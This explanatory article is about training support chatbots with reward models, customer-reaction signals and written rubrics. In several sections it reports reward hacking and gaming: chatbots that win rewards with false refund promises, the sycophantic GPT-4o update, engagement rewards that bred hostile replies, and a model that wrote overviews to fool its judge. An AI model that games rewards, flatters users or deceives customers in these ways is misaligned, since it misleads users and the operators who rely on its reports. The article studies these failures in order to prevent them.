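A company can't use the formula to decide in advance when to stop, because it can't calculate where the peak lies for, say, 5,000 comparisons of support replies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear rule for how it affects the constants. The experiment also leaves out annotators' mistakes, because the gold model defines what counts as good.

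DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality, measured by GPT-4's preferences, also rises and then falls with DPO and similar methods. Gao and colleagues' formula had half the error of a quadratic in the distance, but a quadratic in *d*, the square root of the distance, fitted about as well. The exact shape of the curve is therefore less certain than the fact that quality peaks.

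### Finding the peak and collecting fresh comparisons

To look for the peak directly, the lamp company could save five versions of the chatbot during training and have support agents compare each one's replies with the original chatbot's on 200 messages. At a minute per comparison, this would take about 17 hours. The margin of error for each version would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to notice a serious decline but too large to find the exact peak. The company should use the version that agents like best, even if a later one has a higher learned score.

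Stopping early limits the damage from reply D but leaves the reward model's score for D at 3. Fresh comparisons can correct that score, because once the chatbot starts to write D, agents who know the rules will choose A instead, and the reward model can learn from those choices. If D's score fell to its true value of −2, training at *β* = 0.25 would give an average true score of 1.15 instead of −1.57. The chatbot might then find another reply that the reward model overrates, so the company would need to repeat the process.

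However, new comparisons only bring the learned score closer to what the annotators choose. If the annotators still didn't know the photo rule, each round would further reward the chatbot for breaking it.

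## Can customers' own reactions replace annotators?

A company with a working chatbot already collects thousands of judgements without paying for them. Customers click "helpful", thank the chatbot, repeat their question, ask for a human or close the window. Almost every conversation produces some reaction, and these reactions seem closer than annotators' ratings to the result the company wants. An annotator can only guess whether the six-step wifi fix will make sense to a customer, while the customer finds out by trying it.

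But few customers know the refund policy. Someone who receives reply B, the effusive one that wrongly promises a refund without a photo, will probably thank the chatbot for it.

### From a reaction to a reward

The simplest method is to label each past reply 1 if the conversation counted as resolved and 0 if it didn't. A reward model learns to predict the label, and RLHF uses the prediction as the score. KTO can instead train on the labels directly, because it doesn't need comparisons.

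Each customer sees only one reply, so the label depends on how hard the problem was as well as how good the reply was. If 90% of password questions end in a resolution but only 40% of wifi questions do, even a clumsy reply about passwords will usually get a 1. Methods such as RLOO largely avoid this because they compare scores for replies to the same message. Hidden differences between customers are harder to remove. If the old chatbot wrote its shortest replies mainly to people who were already angry, short replies will look worse than they are. To prevent this, the company could assign customers at random to different versions of the chatbot.

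A single reaction is also weak evidence of how good the reply was. Suppose one explanation of the wifi fix resolves 70% of conversations and another resolves 68%. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need about 8,400 conversations with each explanation to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If support agents picked the better explanation 80% of the time, about 20 comparisons would be enough.

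### Assumed and confirmed resolutions

Fin is a support chatbot that the software company Intercom developed and sold to other businesses. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) distinguishes assumed resolutions, where the customer leaves without giving feedback or going on to a human agent, from confirmed resolutions, where the customer says that the answer helped. Intercom described charging businesses $0.99 per resolution, so miscounting resolutions also makes the bill wrong.

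Here is how several conversations with the lamp company would count under those definitions:

| What happened | What the customer does | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The wifi fix worked | Says thanks | Confirmed resolution |
| The wifi fix worked | Leaves | Assumed resolution |
| The customer gave up and bought another lamp | Leaves | Assumed resolution |
| The customer believed a false promise of a refund | Says thanks | Confirmed resolution |
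| The chatbot correctly refused a refund | Says the answer didn't help | Unresolved |

A confirmed resolution rules out customers who silently gave up, but not those who believed a false answer. The last row also penalises the chatbot for telling the truth. One of Intercom's examples of negative feedback is a customer who answers "Nope, try again" after hearing that no refund is available, though that answer may have been correct.

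Software can also misread what customers write. Intercom had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet recheck 5,000 messages that another language model had classified. By Claude's judgement, about 14% of the messages classified as positive feedback were not positive feedback, and the classifier had missed about 11% of the messages that were. In one case, a customer with a locked card wrote "Yes please" to accept the offer of a human agent, and the classifier labelled this as a sign that the chatbot's answer had helped. A smaller model Intercom trained for the task classified that message correctly but had similar error rates overall. These error rates depend on Claude's labels, which may also contain mistakes.

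### How Intercom used resolutions

Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, described the company's methods on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026. Intercom had trained a "resolution model" to predict whether an answer would resolve a customer's question, and it used that prediction as one part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Other parts covered length and formatting, and AI judges supplied some of the scores. The training didn't use live reactions, because the model being trained wrote new answers that no customer had seen.

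Before releasing a new model, Intercom tested it on live conversations. Staff checked that assumed resolutions had gone up, that confirmed ones hadn't gone down, and that the ratio between them was roughly constant. Reid said that the company needed to avoid building "a deflection machine", meaning a chatbot that gets rid of customers without helping them. He put confirmed resolutions at 30–40% of the number of assumed ones, which would make roughly three quarters of all resolutions silent. (He also gave 30–40% as the share of all answers that customers confirm, which would make silent ones less common.)

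These checks are useful, but a chatbot that lies could pass them. Suppose the lamp company has 1,000 conversations with each of three chatbots. The second makes it harder to reach a human, so 100 more customers give up. The third makes false promises to 100 customers who would otherwise have asked for a human, and they react like any other satisfied customers:

| Chatbot | Confirmed | Assumed | Passed to a human | Resolution rate | Assumed per confirmed |
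|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 450 | 350 | 65% | 2.25 |
| Hard to get past | 200 | 550 | 250 | 75% | 2.75 |
| Makes false promises | 231 | 519 | 250 | 75% | 2.25 |

The changed ratio reveals the problem with the second chatbot, but the third looks like a clear improvement. As another safeguard, Intercom tested each new model on false answers that businesses had reported. This helps with errors that somebody has noticed.

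Reid also found that slower answers almost always led to more resolutions, including confirmed ones. He suggested that customers may think the chatbot has done more work. A longer answer takes longer to write, so it may get more resolutions even if the extra words are useless. Rewarding resolutions alone could make a chatbot less concise, so a separate reward for conciseness may be worth having.

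Intercom cares about differences as small as a tenth of a percentage point. At a resolution rate of 70%, reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 3.3 million conversations with each version. Fin had enough traffic for this, and Reid described one test with several million interactions. If the lamp company split a month's 50,000 conversations between two versions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.8 points.

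### The claims for Apex

In March 2026, Intercom began using its own model, Apex 1.0, to write Fin's answers in English chats and emails. Intercom started from an open-weight model that it declined to name. According to VentureBeat, the further training included reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. Intercom claimed that Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6% and two other models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each resolved 71.1%. It also claimed that Apex produced 65% fewer hallucinations (made-up statements) than Sonnet 4.6.

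On Fin's two million conversations a week, two percentage points would mean 40,000 more resolutions, worth about $40,000 a week to Intercom at $0.99 each. The company also said that Apex answered in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model. If slower answers usually get more resolutions, as Reid said, Apex's advantage can't come from slower answers.

Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reports that a large gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. The announcement gives no control group for this case, and Intercom presumably picked a customer with good results.

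Fin claims that its latest version, Apex 2.0, gets 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. Confirmed resolutions are a better measure than the overall resolution rate because they exclude customers who silently gave up. But the 8.6% is probably a relative increase, so a confirmed rate of 20% with Apex 1.0 would become 21.7% with Apex 2.0. Fin doesn't give the starting rate, the number of conversations or the method for counting hallucinations.

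No independent test of either version seems to be public. VentureBeat called it an open question whether the claims for Apex 1.0 would hold up. Outsiders can't easily check, because Intercom offered the model only as part of Fin. A business that uses Fin could check by having its support agents read a random sample of resolved conversations and count the false answers.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding resolutions, because Apex also had other training and a different starting model. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026), the podcast host's summary of Reid's interview, attributes most of the earlier rise in Fin's resolution rate, from 30% to nearly 70%, to systems around the main model, such as document search and ranking. Those systems did learn from customers' reactions. Fin describes training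 its search on successful conversations, so that it finds the documents most likely to resolve a question. This is safer than using reactions to reward the wording of replies, because a search model doesn't write replies and so can't make up a refund.

Intercom renamed itself Fin in May 2026, and Salesforce agreed to buy it for $3.6 billion. *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the purchase had closed by 10 September. ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports Fin's latest claim, a 76% resolution rate across more than 12,000 businesses. It also mentions a survey about AI customer service in general, in which half of customers said the transactions don't work. The survey is compatible with Fin's figure, but it is a reason to find out what silent customers think before counting them as satisfied.

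### Chatbots that learned from other reactions

Researchers have also tried rewarding reactions that have nothing to do with solving a problem. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) took public conversations with BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot, and judged each of its replies by what the person did next, such as how much they wrote and how positive they sounded. Human evaluators found that the resulting chatbots improved on the original. However, optimising for longer conversations led to more controversial or unfriendly replies, while optimising for positive sentiment or reactions made such replies less common. This is a better result than Jaques and colleagues got from their handwritten reward for cheerful users.

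An argument can keep people typing as well as a pleasant chat can, so it makes sense that rewarding longer conversations encouraged hostility. In customer support, long conversations are usually a bad sign. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023) reports that selecting replies with a reward model trained on user behaviour made conversations on the Chai platform up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Those results are a commercial success for a companion app, but a support customer whose lamp won't connect doesn't want a longer conversation, and will come back if the first answer failed.

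Meta later tried a more explicit signal, the "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply this reaction. They combined the prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, because reactions are rare and some users give misleading ones on purpose. In live tests, training on the combined reward raised the number of love reactions by 28%.

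The researchers also found reward hacking when they optimised for love reactions, and had to balance the rewards carefully. The 28% increase shows that the method can raise the reaction it targets, but not that the answers were 28% better or that users who didn't react liked them more. A support company would probably have a further problem, because customers are more likely to give a love reaction to a refund than to a correct explanation of why they can't have one.

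### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the explanation it published the next day, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

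In a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considered these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had limited sycophancy.

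Adding users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.8 for a flattering one, and users give a thumbs-up to the honest answer 60% of the time and the flattering one 90% of the time. If the company adds the thumbs-up rate to the reward with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer still scores higher, by 1.30 to 1.25. With a weight of 1 and the same main reward, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.7 to 1.6.

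Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations were positive, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases checked specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. The live trial couldn't have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because its results also depended on what users liked.

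The company said it would treat behaviour problems, such as sycophancy or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when other measures looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations and let some users try updates early. It also planned to change its training methods and its standing instructions to the model.

OpenAI's accounts don't prove that the ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company thought that several changes that each looked helpful alone may have combined badly. It didn't publish a test with the ratings removed. Even so, this is the clearest public case of a company partly attributing a serious fault in a deployed chatbot to a reward based on users' reactions.

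### Combining reactions with comparisons

Reactions and comparisons have different weaknesses:

| | Customers' reactions | Annotators' comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Some reaction in nearly every conversation, though explicit feedback is rarer | Usually a few thousand |
| Delay | Seconds for a click, but days or weeks for a refund that never arrives | However long it takes to schedule the work |
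| Bias | Towards welcome answers, and towards customers who bother to respond | Towards the annotators' own tastes and assumptions |
| Detecting a false answer | Poor unless the customer already knows the facts or comes back later | Good if annotators know the policy and check it |

The lamp company can fix some of the weaknesses of customer reactions by leaving each label open for two weeks. If a customer thanks the chatbot for reply B but then asks where the money is, the case will count as unresolved. This follows *RLHS*, in which judgements made after the outcome led to better advice. Some customers who believed a false answer will never come back, though, so the company also needs to check replies against its policies. A reply that fails the check should get the lowest reward, however grateful the customer was.

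The company can also use its staff to check how often each kind of reaction means the problem was solved. Support agents could read 200 assumed and 200 confirmed resolutions, chosen at random, and decide whether each problem was really solved. If they found that 60% of the assumed resolutions and 90% of the confirmed ones were real, the company could train on labels of 0.6 and 0.9 instead of treating both as 1. With samples this small, each figure could be off by up to about 7 points. The figures may also vary by topic, because customers probably give up more often on a wifi problem than on a question about opening hours.

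Customers' reactions can help the company choose what its annotators compare. If customers often ask for a human after a particular explanation of the wifi fix, annotators can compare several new versions of it. They should also compare replies from conversations that seemed to go well, because otherwise they would rarely see false promises that pleased customers.

A company with only 50,000 conversations a month should probably leave reactions out of the reward at first. It can train the chatbot with comparisons and policy checks, then run a live test on customers to see whether escalations and repeat contacts have fallen. Once the company trains on resolutions, a higher resolution rate is no longer independent evidence that customers are getting better help.

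## Can the standard be written in words instead?

A programmer can't turn "apologise once, then give the next step" into a formula. Code can count the word "sorry", but it can't detect whether "That's no way for a lamp to arrive" is an apology, or whether "We'll be in touch" counts as a next step. Current language models can usually classify both correctly. So people may still be able to put part of a standard into words when nobody can write it as code, and Spangher and colleagues' results suggest that this part could be large.

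A company can use such a text in three ways. It can skip training and put the text in the chatbot's prompt, the standing instructions that come with every customer message. It can give the text to an AI judge that compares replies in place of annotators. Or it can break the text into a rubric, a list of criteria, and reward the chatbot for each criterion a reply meets.

### A prompt and no training

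A prompt takes an afternoon to write, and if the company stops asking for photos, someone can delete the line about them. The developers who improved the written instructions of five support chatbots and postponed fine-tuning also reported higher satisfaction.

A less encouraging result comes from Meituan, the delivery company that used DPO to correct its chatbot's faults. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated complaints about late, damaged and missing food, with a language model playing the customers. The chatbot could issue vouchers, but the company wanted it to do so in fewer than 30% of conversations. Without further training, GPT-4.1 scored 25.3 out of 28 for communication and 10.6 out of 12 for logic, but it issued vouchers in 70% of the harder conversations. Three other large models did so in 77% to 93%.

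This is a hard test for a prompt, because a chatbot in one conversation can't know how many vouchers it has issued in the others. An instruction such as "Ask for a photo before promising a refund" applies within a single conversation and should be easier to follow. GPT-4.1 is also well behind today's best models. But the result shows that a chatbot can write good replies and still give too much away. Ibrahim and colleagues found that simply asking a model to be warm tended to increase its errors, which is another reason to test a prompt before relying on it. For such a test, support agents could read 200 of the chatbot's replies and mark which ones they would send.

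### An AI judge with written instructions

The company could instead tell an AI judge to prefer the reply that follows the refund policy and, if both do, the one that acknowledges the customer's trouble in fewer words. Given the photo rule, the judge should choose reply A, the brief apology that asks for a photo, over reply B, the effusive one that promises a refund without one. Its choices can then serve as preference data for DPO. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) credits Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, with pioneering the use of written principles to guide feedback from a language model.

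Written criteria often make AI judges more accurate. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite choose between pairs of replies where the better one was already known. Its average accuracy over ten tests was 64.9% when it compared the replies directly and 71.3% when it first received criteria that another model had written for the request. The gain was largest for requests with precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. For ordinary chat, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%, perhaps because the judge paid more attention to the criteria than to how the reply came across. A support message about a broken lamp has something in common with both kinds of request.

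Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found that criteria helped judges of every size they tried, and helped the smallest most. Each judge scored a medical answer that practitioners had approved and a version the researchers had deliberately altered. Most pairs of support replies would differ less clearly.

### A five-item rubric for the broken lamp

A rubric gives each reply a score of its own, so it can serve directly as a reward. In the simplest version, every item counts equally:

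reward = items passed / total items.

Here is a rubric for the lamp message, applied to A, B and the curt reply C:

| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises nothing that company policy forbids | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Acknowledges the customer's trouble | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Sounds friendly | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Says what happens next | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Uses no more than 60 words | Pass | Pass | Pass |
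| Reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A ranks first, but B ranks above C despite making a false promise. Training would therefore push a chatbot that usually wrote like C towards writing like B whenever it failed to write like A.

Weighting the items can help. The reward is then the total weight of the items passed divided by the total weight of all items. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If the lamp company labelled the promise essential, the word limit optional and the rest important, B would still win, scoring 0.71 to C's 0.59. With the other weights unchanged, C would win only if the promise had a weight above 1.4, and B would still get some reward for its warmth.

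A mandatory item fixes this case. If any reply that breaks policy scores 0, then A scores 1.0, C scores 0.6 and B scores 0.

Mandatory items can lower a model's overall scores, though. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three models with a similar rule, which they called Veto. Averaged over six tests of general requests, writing, emotional intelligence, science and health, these models scored 3.3 to 4.3 points lower than models trained with equal weights. One likely reason is that when every reply in a batch fails the mandatory item, they all score 0, so training can't favour the least bad one. The lamp company could reduce this problem by first teaching the chatbot the photo rule through a prompt or example replies. It might also accept a small loss in average quality in return for fewer false promises, which the six tests didn't measure.

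### Rubrics against learned reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers started with 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. For each request, a large language model read several answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned the list into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model then scored two new answers on each question, with help from a program where code could check the point. The higher-scoring answer became the preferred one in a DPO training pair.

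For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, choosing the preferred answers. All versions started from the same model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with every constraint met (FollowBench) | 71.4% | 75.3% | 69.5% | 70.4% |
| Individual requirements met (InFoBench) | 78.1% | 84.1% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
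| Win rate on general requests, adjusted for length (AlpacaEval) | 36.2% | 37.1% | 41.5% | 38.1% |
| Win rate on hard general requests, adjusted for style (Arena-Hard) | 42.8% | 48.4% | 50.3% | 46.4% |

Checklists did better when the request contained explicit requirements, but Skywork did better on general requests, so the paper's title is too broad. Even within FollowBench, the checklist version's advantage was mainly on content constraints, where it scored 66.4% to ArmoRM's 58.4%. On style constraints, it scored 90.7% to ArmoRM's 89.3%. If support replies follow the same pattern, rubrics would help more with giving all six steps of the wifi fix than with sounding kind.

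The checklist itself seems to matter, not just the large model that applied it. The same model scoring answers without a checklist reached only 70.3% on FollowBench. In one example, where the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, the model without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

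Grading all those answers took about four days on a machine with eight high-end processors, because the judge scored each item 25 times and the software averaged the scores. At that rate, 5,000 pairs would take three or four hours, so the computing bill shouldn't put off a company with a single chatbot.

Gunjal and colleagues report that training with rubrics improved scores on HealthBench, a test that uses doctors' criteria to grade answers about health, by up to 31% relative to training with an AI judge that rated answers from 1 to 10. They did not compare rubrics with a reward model learned from comparisons. GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o mini rates highly.

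Their other results are more useful to someone writing a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. The trained chatbot scored 35.9% when a language model wrote the criteria with a good answer to refer to, 32.0% when the model had no such answer, and 34.8% when people wrote the criteria. In a separate test, the chatbot scored 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them, so removing the labels did no harm. The lamp company should therefore probably collect good replies to each kind of message before it sets exact weights.

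None of these experiments compared a rubric and a reward model based on the same staff's knowledge. Skywork and ArmoRM were trained on general preference data, and neither was given explicit requirements for each request. A reward model trained on comparisons by agents who know the photo rule could do much better on refund replies.

### Scoring every turn at Meituan

Gao, Zhang and colleagues also used written principles as a reward in customer service. A language model checked each turn against principles of dialogue logic, empathy and business compliance. It gave 0 for a violation, 0.5 for partial compliance and 1 for full compliance, and the software added up the scores using fixed weights. Suppose the weights were 0.5 for policy, 0.3 for a clear next step and 0.2 for empathy. C would score 0.8, and B would score 0.35 if the model gave it 0.5 for a next step that is clear but false.

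The full reward added the simulated customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation and subtracted a penalty for vouchers. The software raised the penalty when the chatbot issued too many vouchers and lowered it when it issued few. These are the results for the harder conversations:

| Model | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Communication (0 to 28) | Logic (0 to 12) | Conversations with a voucher |
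|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no further training | 1.91 | 25.29 | 10.59 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, prompt only | 1.88 | 22.89 | 8.92 | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, imitating good conversations | 2.15 | 24.63 | 10.11 | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on the full reward | 3.05 | 27.43 | 11.34 | 27.5% |

A fairly small model trained this way beat a much larger one on every measure. Imitating human agents improved the chatbot's replies but made it more generous with vouchers than prompting did, possibly because the agents had been generous too.

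The researchers tested what the principles contributed by removing parts of the reward for a smaller version of the model. Without the principles, its logic score fell from 10.07 to 9.56. With only the principles, logic was slightly higher, at 10.21, but satisfaction fell from 2.74 to 2.42 and the voucher rate rose from 30.8% to 41.2%. So the written principles improved the conduct they described but did little for results they left out.

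No real customers took part in the study. One language model played the customers, rated their satisfaction and checked whether the chatbot followed the principles. A chatbot that learned to give responses this model rates highly would therefore do well in the simulated conversations and on both measures. The study also did not include a chatbot trained on human comparisons.

### Using comparisons to write the criteria

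A language model can also try to work out the criteria from people's choices between replies. Liu and colleagues gave a model each request with the preferred and rejected answers, and it wrote "hard rules" for explicit requirements in the request and "principles" for more general qualities. A model might write "asks for a photo before offering a refund" from a choice of A over B, and "shows in a few words that someone has registered the problem" from a choice of A over C.

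The researchers then had the model choose between the same two answers using its own criteria, and discarded the criteria if it picked the rejected answer. They used the remaining criteria to train one small model to write criteria for new requests and another to choose between answers with them. Together, the two models scored 70.1% on the ten tests described above, compared with 61.7% for the best other judge of similar size. On ordinary chat, another judge scored higher, with 92.1% to their 88.2%.

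The filter removes criteria that contradict a choice, but not those that reach the right choice for the wrong reason, such as "Uses fewer than 40 words", which also picks A over B. A company could catch such mistakes by trying each criterion on other comparisons. The word limit, for example, would fail if agents preferred the full 120-word answer about the wifi. The company could also have agents note why they chose a reply, as Airbnb does, and show those notes to the model.

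Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, went further and used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the rubrics. They studied emotional support, where a person may want comfort at one point and advice at another. At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far, writes criteria for understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them to act, and sets a weight for each. Three people judged each of the 2,800 pairs of replies in the training data. The model received more reward when an AI judge using its rubric scored the preferred reply above the rejected one.

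On 166 new pairs, the preferred reply scored higher in 59.4% of pairs, up from 47.6%. The rejected reply also scored higher slightly more often, in 29.1% of pairs instead of 28.3%. The extra wins came from pairs that had previously tied, so the new rubrics reduced ties but not the number of pairs ranked the wrong way round. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Chatbots trained with these rubrics did much better, though. Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology chose among replies from three chatbots without knowing which was which. They picked the rubric-trained one 51.5% of the time and each of the others about 24%. On a test with simulated users, its score fell from 91.4 to 41.6 when the researchers replaced the changing criteria with a fixed set, and to 64.2 when they fixed only the criteria's weights. This is good evidence for letting criteria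 depend on the situation. Training with a conventional reward model led to a score of only 22.9, but that model came from an earlier project and wasn't trained on the same 2,800 pairs, so the comparison is weak evidence that rubrics beat learned scores.

### Bad replies that pass every item

A rubric rewards any answer that meets its wording. B passes "says what happens next" even though what it says is false. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. That answer gets full marks from a rubric that checks only the name.

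The proposed remedy is to look for such answers before training begins. One language model writes a poor answer that passes every item, and another confirms that it is poor. A third rewrites the rubric so that the answer fails, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. For the lamp rubric, such an answer might be "Sorry about your lamp! Please send a photo and we'll look into it." It passes all five items but never mentions the refund. The company could then change the fourth item to "says what the customer must do and what they will get".

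The researchers tested the rubrics by counting how often the better of two answers scored higher. Over nine sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, and the best competing method reached 74.0%. The gain was 12.8 points for one set of maths problems and 4.1 for chat. In the same tests, the rubric writer from Liu and colleagues' project averaged 68.0%, lower than a newer, general-purpose model that was simply asked for a rubric. This suggests that a company should try asking a good model for a rubric before training its own rubric writer.

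The chatbot can also exploit the way the AI judge reads a reply. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. A support chatbot might similarly write "This reply apologises for the damage and explains the refund process", and a careless judge might pass it on both points. The researchers added an item to every checklist that required a direct answer with no unnecessary information and a tone that suits the request. They don't report how much this helped. The item would count against B's gushing, but the judge would still have to decide how much sympathy is unnecessary.

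### Easy items and hard ones

A chatbot may learn to sound friendly within a few hours of training, while still leaving out steps of the wifi fix. If the reward is an average, a reply that does well on four easy items can beat one that gets the difficult item right. *Focal Reward* deals with this by reducing the weight of items that the best current replies already satisfy. In plain notation, and leaving out a small constant,

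new weight = old weight × (1 − *P*)²,

where *P* is the average score on that item as a share of full marks, with better replies counting for more. The software then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. If *P* is 0.9 for friendliness and 0.4 for completeness, the factors are 0.01 and 0.36, so completeness gains 36 times as much weight relative to friendliness. This beat the best fixed weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average, depending on the model.

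In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on one group of criteria at a time, such as accuracy, completeness or communication. HealthBench scores rose at all four model sizes they tried, for example from 0.762 to 0.788 for the largest and from 0.750 to 0.761 for the next largest. The order of the groups affected the result.

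Both remedies produced small gains, but either could be risky for a refund rule. Once nearly every reply followed the policy, the formula above would give that item almost no weight. A chatbot that finished its training on tone alone might start making promises again. The company should keep the mandatory item in force throughout training and apply these methods only to the other items.

### Criteria that change during grading

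If Polanyi was right that people know more about a standard than they can list, they will keep finding unwritten criteria and revising the list as they grade, which is known as criteria drift. Suppose support agents grade replies on whether they acknowledge the customer's trouble. After thirty replies, they notice that "We apologise for any inconvenience" keeps passing even though they dislike it every time, so they change the criterion to "names what went wrong". The new wording is better, but the first thirty grades now follow a different standard from the rest.

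The agents should be allowed to change the checklist items, because they found out what they meant by reading replies. The company could have them grade 50 replies and discuss the items they want to change before settling the wording and starting again. An AI judge can regrade thousands of old replies overnight after each change, which people can't. Comparisons between replies are more likely than scores to stay valid after a change. An agent who preferred one reply to another with a stock apology will probably still prefer it, whereas a mark of four out of five means little once one of the five items is different.

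Some systems let a language model revise the criteria while the chatbot trains. Shan and Shao warn that this can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift, since the criteria and the chatbot can move together away from what people wanted. To guard against this, the company could have people approve each revision and check it against a fixed set of comparisons.

### Choosing words, comparisons or both

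A written standard works for anything the company already has as a rule or could state as one, such as the refund policy, identity checks, the steps of a technical fix and what the chatbot must never promise. A rubric is also much easier to correct than preference data when the rules change. If the lamp company dropped the photo requirement, it could edit one rubric item. With preference data, thousands of comparisons in which people preferred the reply asking for a photo would still train the chatbot to ask for one.

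Comparisons suit tone and length, where staff agree on the better reply but give vague or conflicting reasons. They can also test the rubric. The company could have agents compare 400 pairs of replies and count how often the rubric scores their choice higher. If agents agree with each other 80% of the time and the rubric agrees with them 78% of the time, a reward model has little left to learn. If the rubric agrees with them only 65% of the time, someone should read the pairs it got wrong. If agents can say what is missing, the company can add it to the rubric. Otherwise, the company should train a reward model on a larger set of comparisons and use its score alongside the rubric's.

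Combining different kinds of reward has some support. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, describes a study that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either method alone. For the lamp company, a combined reward could be 0 for any reply that breaks policy, and otherwise the rubric's score plus the learned score at a modest weight.

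A small support team should start with a prompt and the 400 comparisons. If agents would send nearly all of the chatbot's replies, the team doesn't need to train anything. If agents can name the remaining faults, the next step is a rubric, which an AI judge can first use to reject bad drafts before customers see them. Collecting thousands of comparisons makes sense when the replies are correct and complete but agents keep rewriting them.
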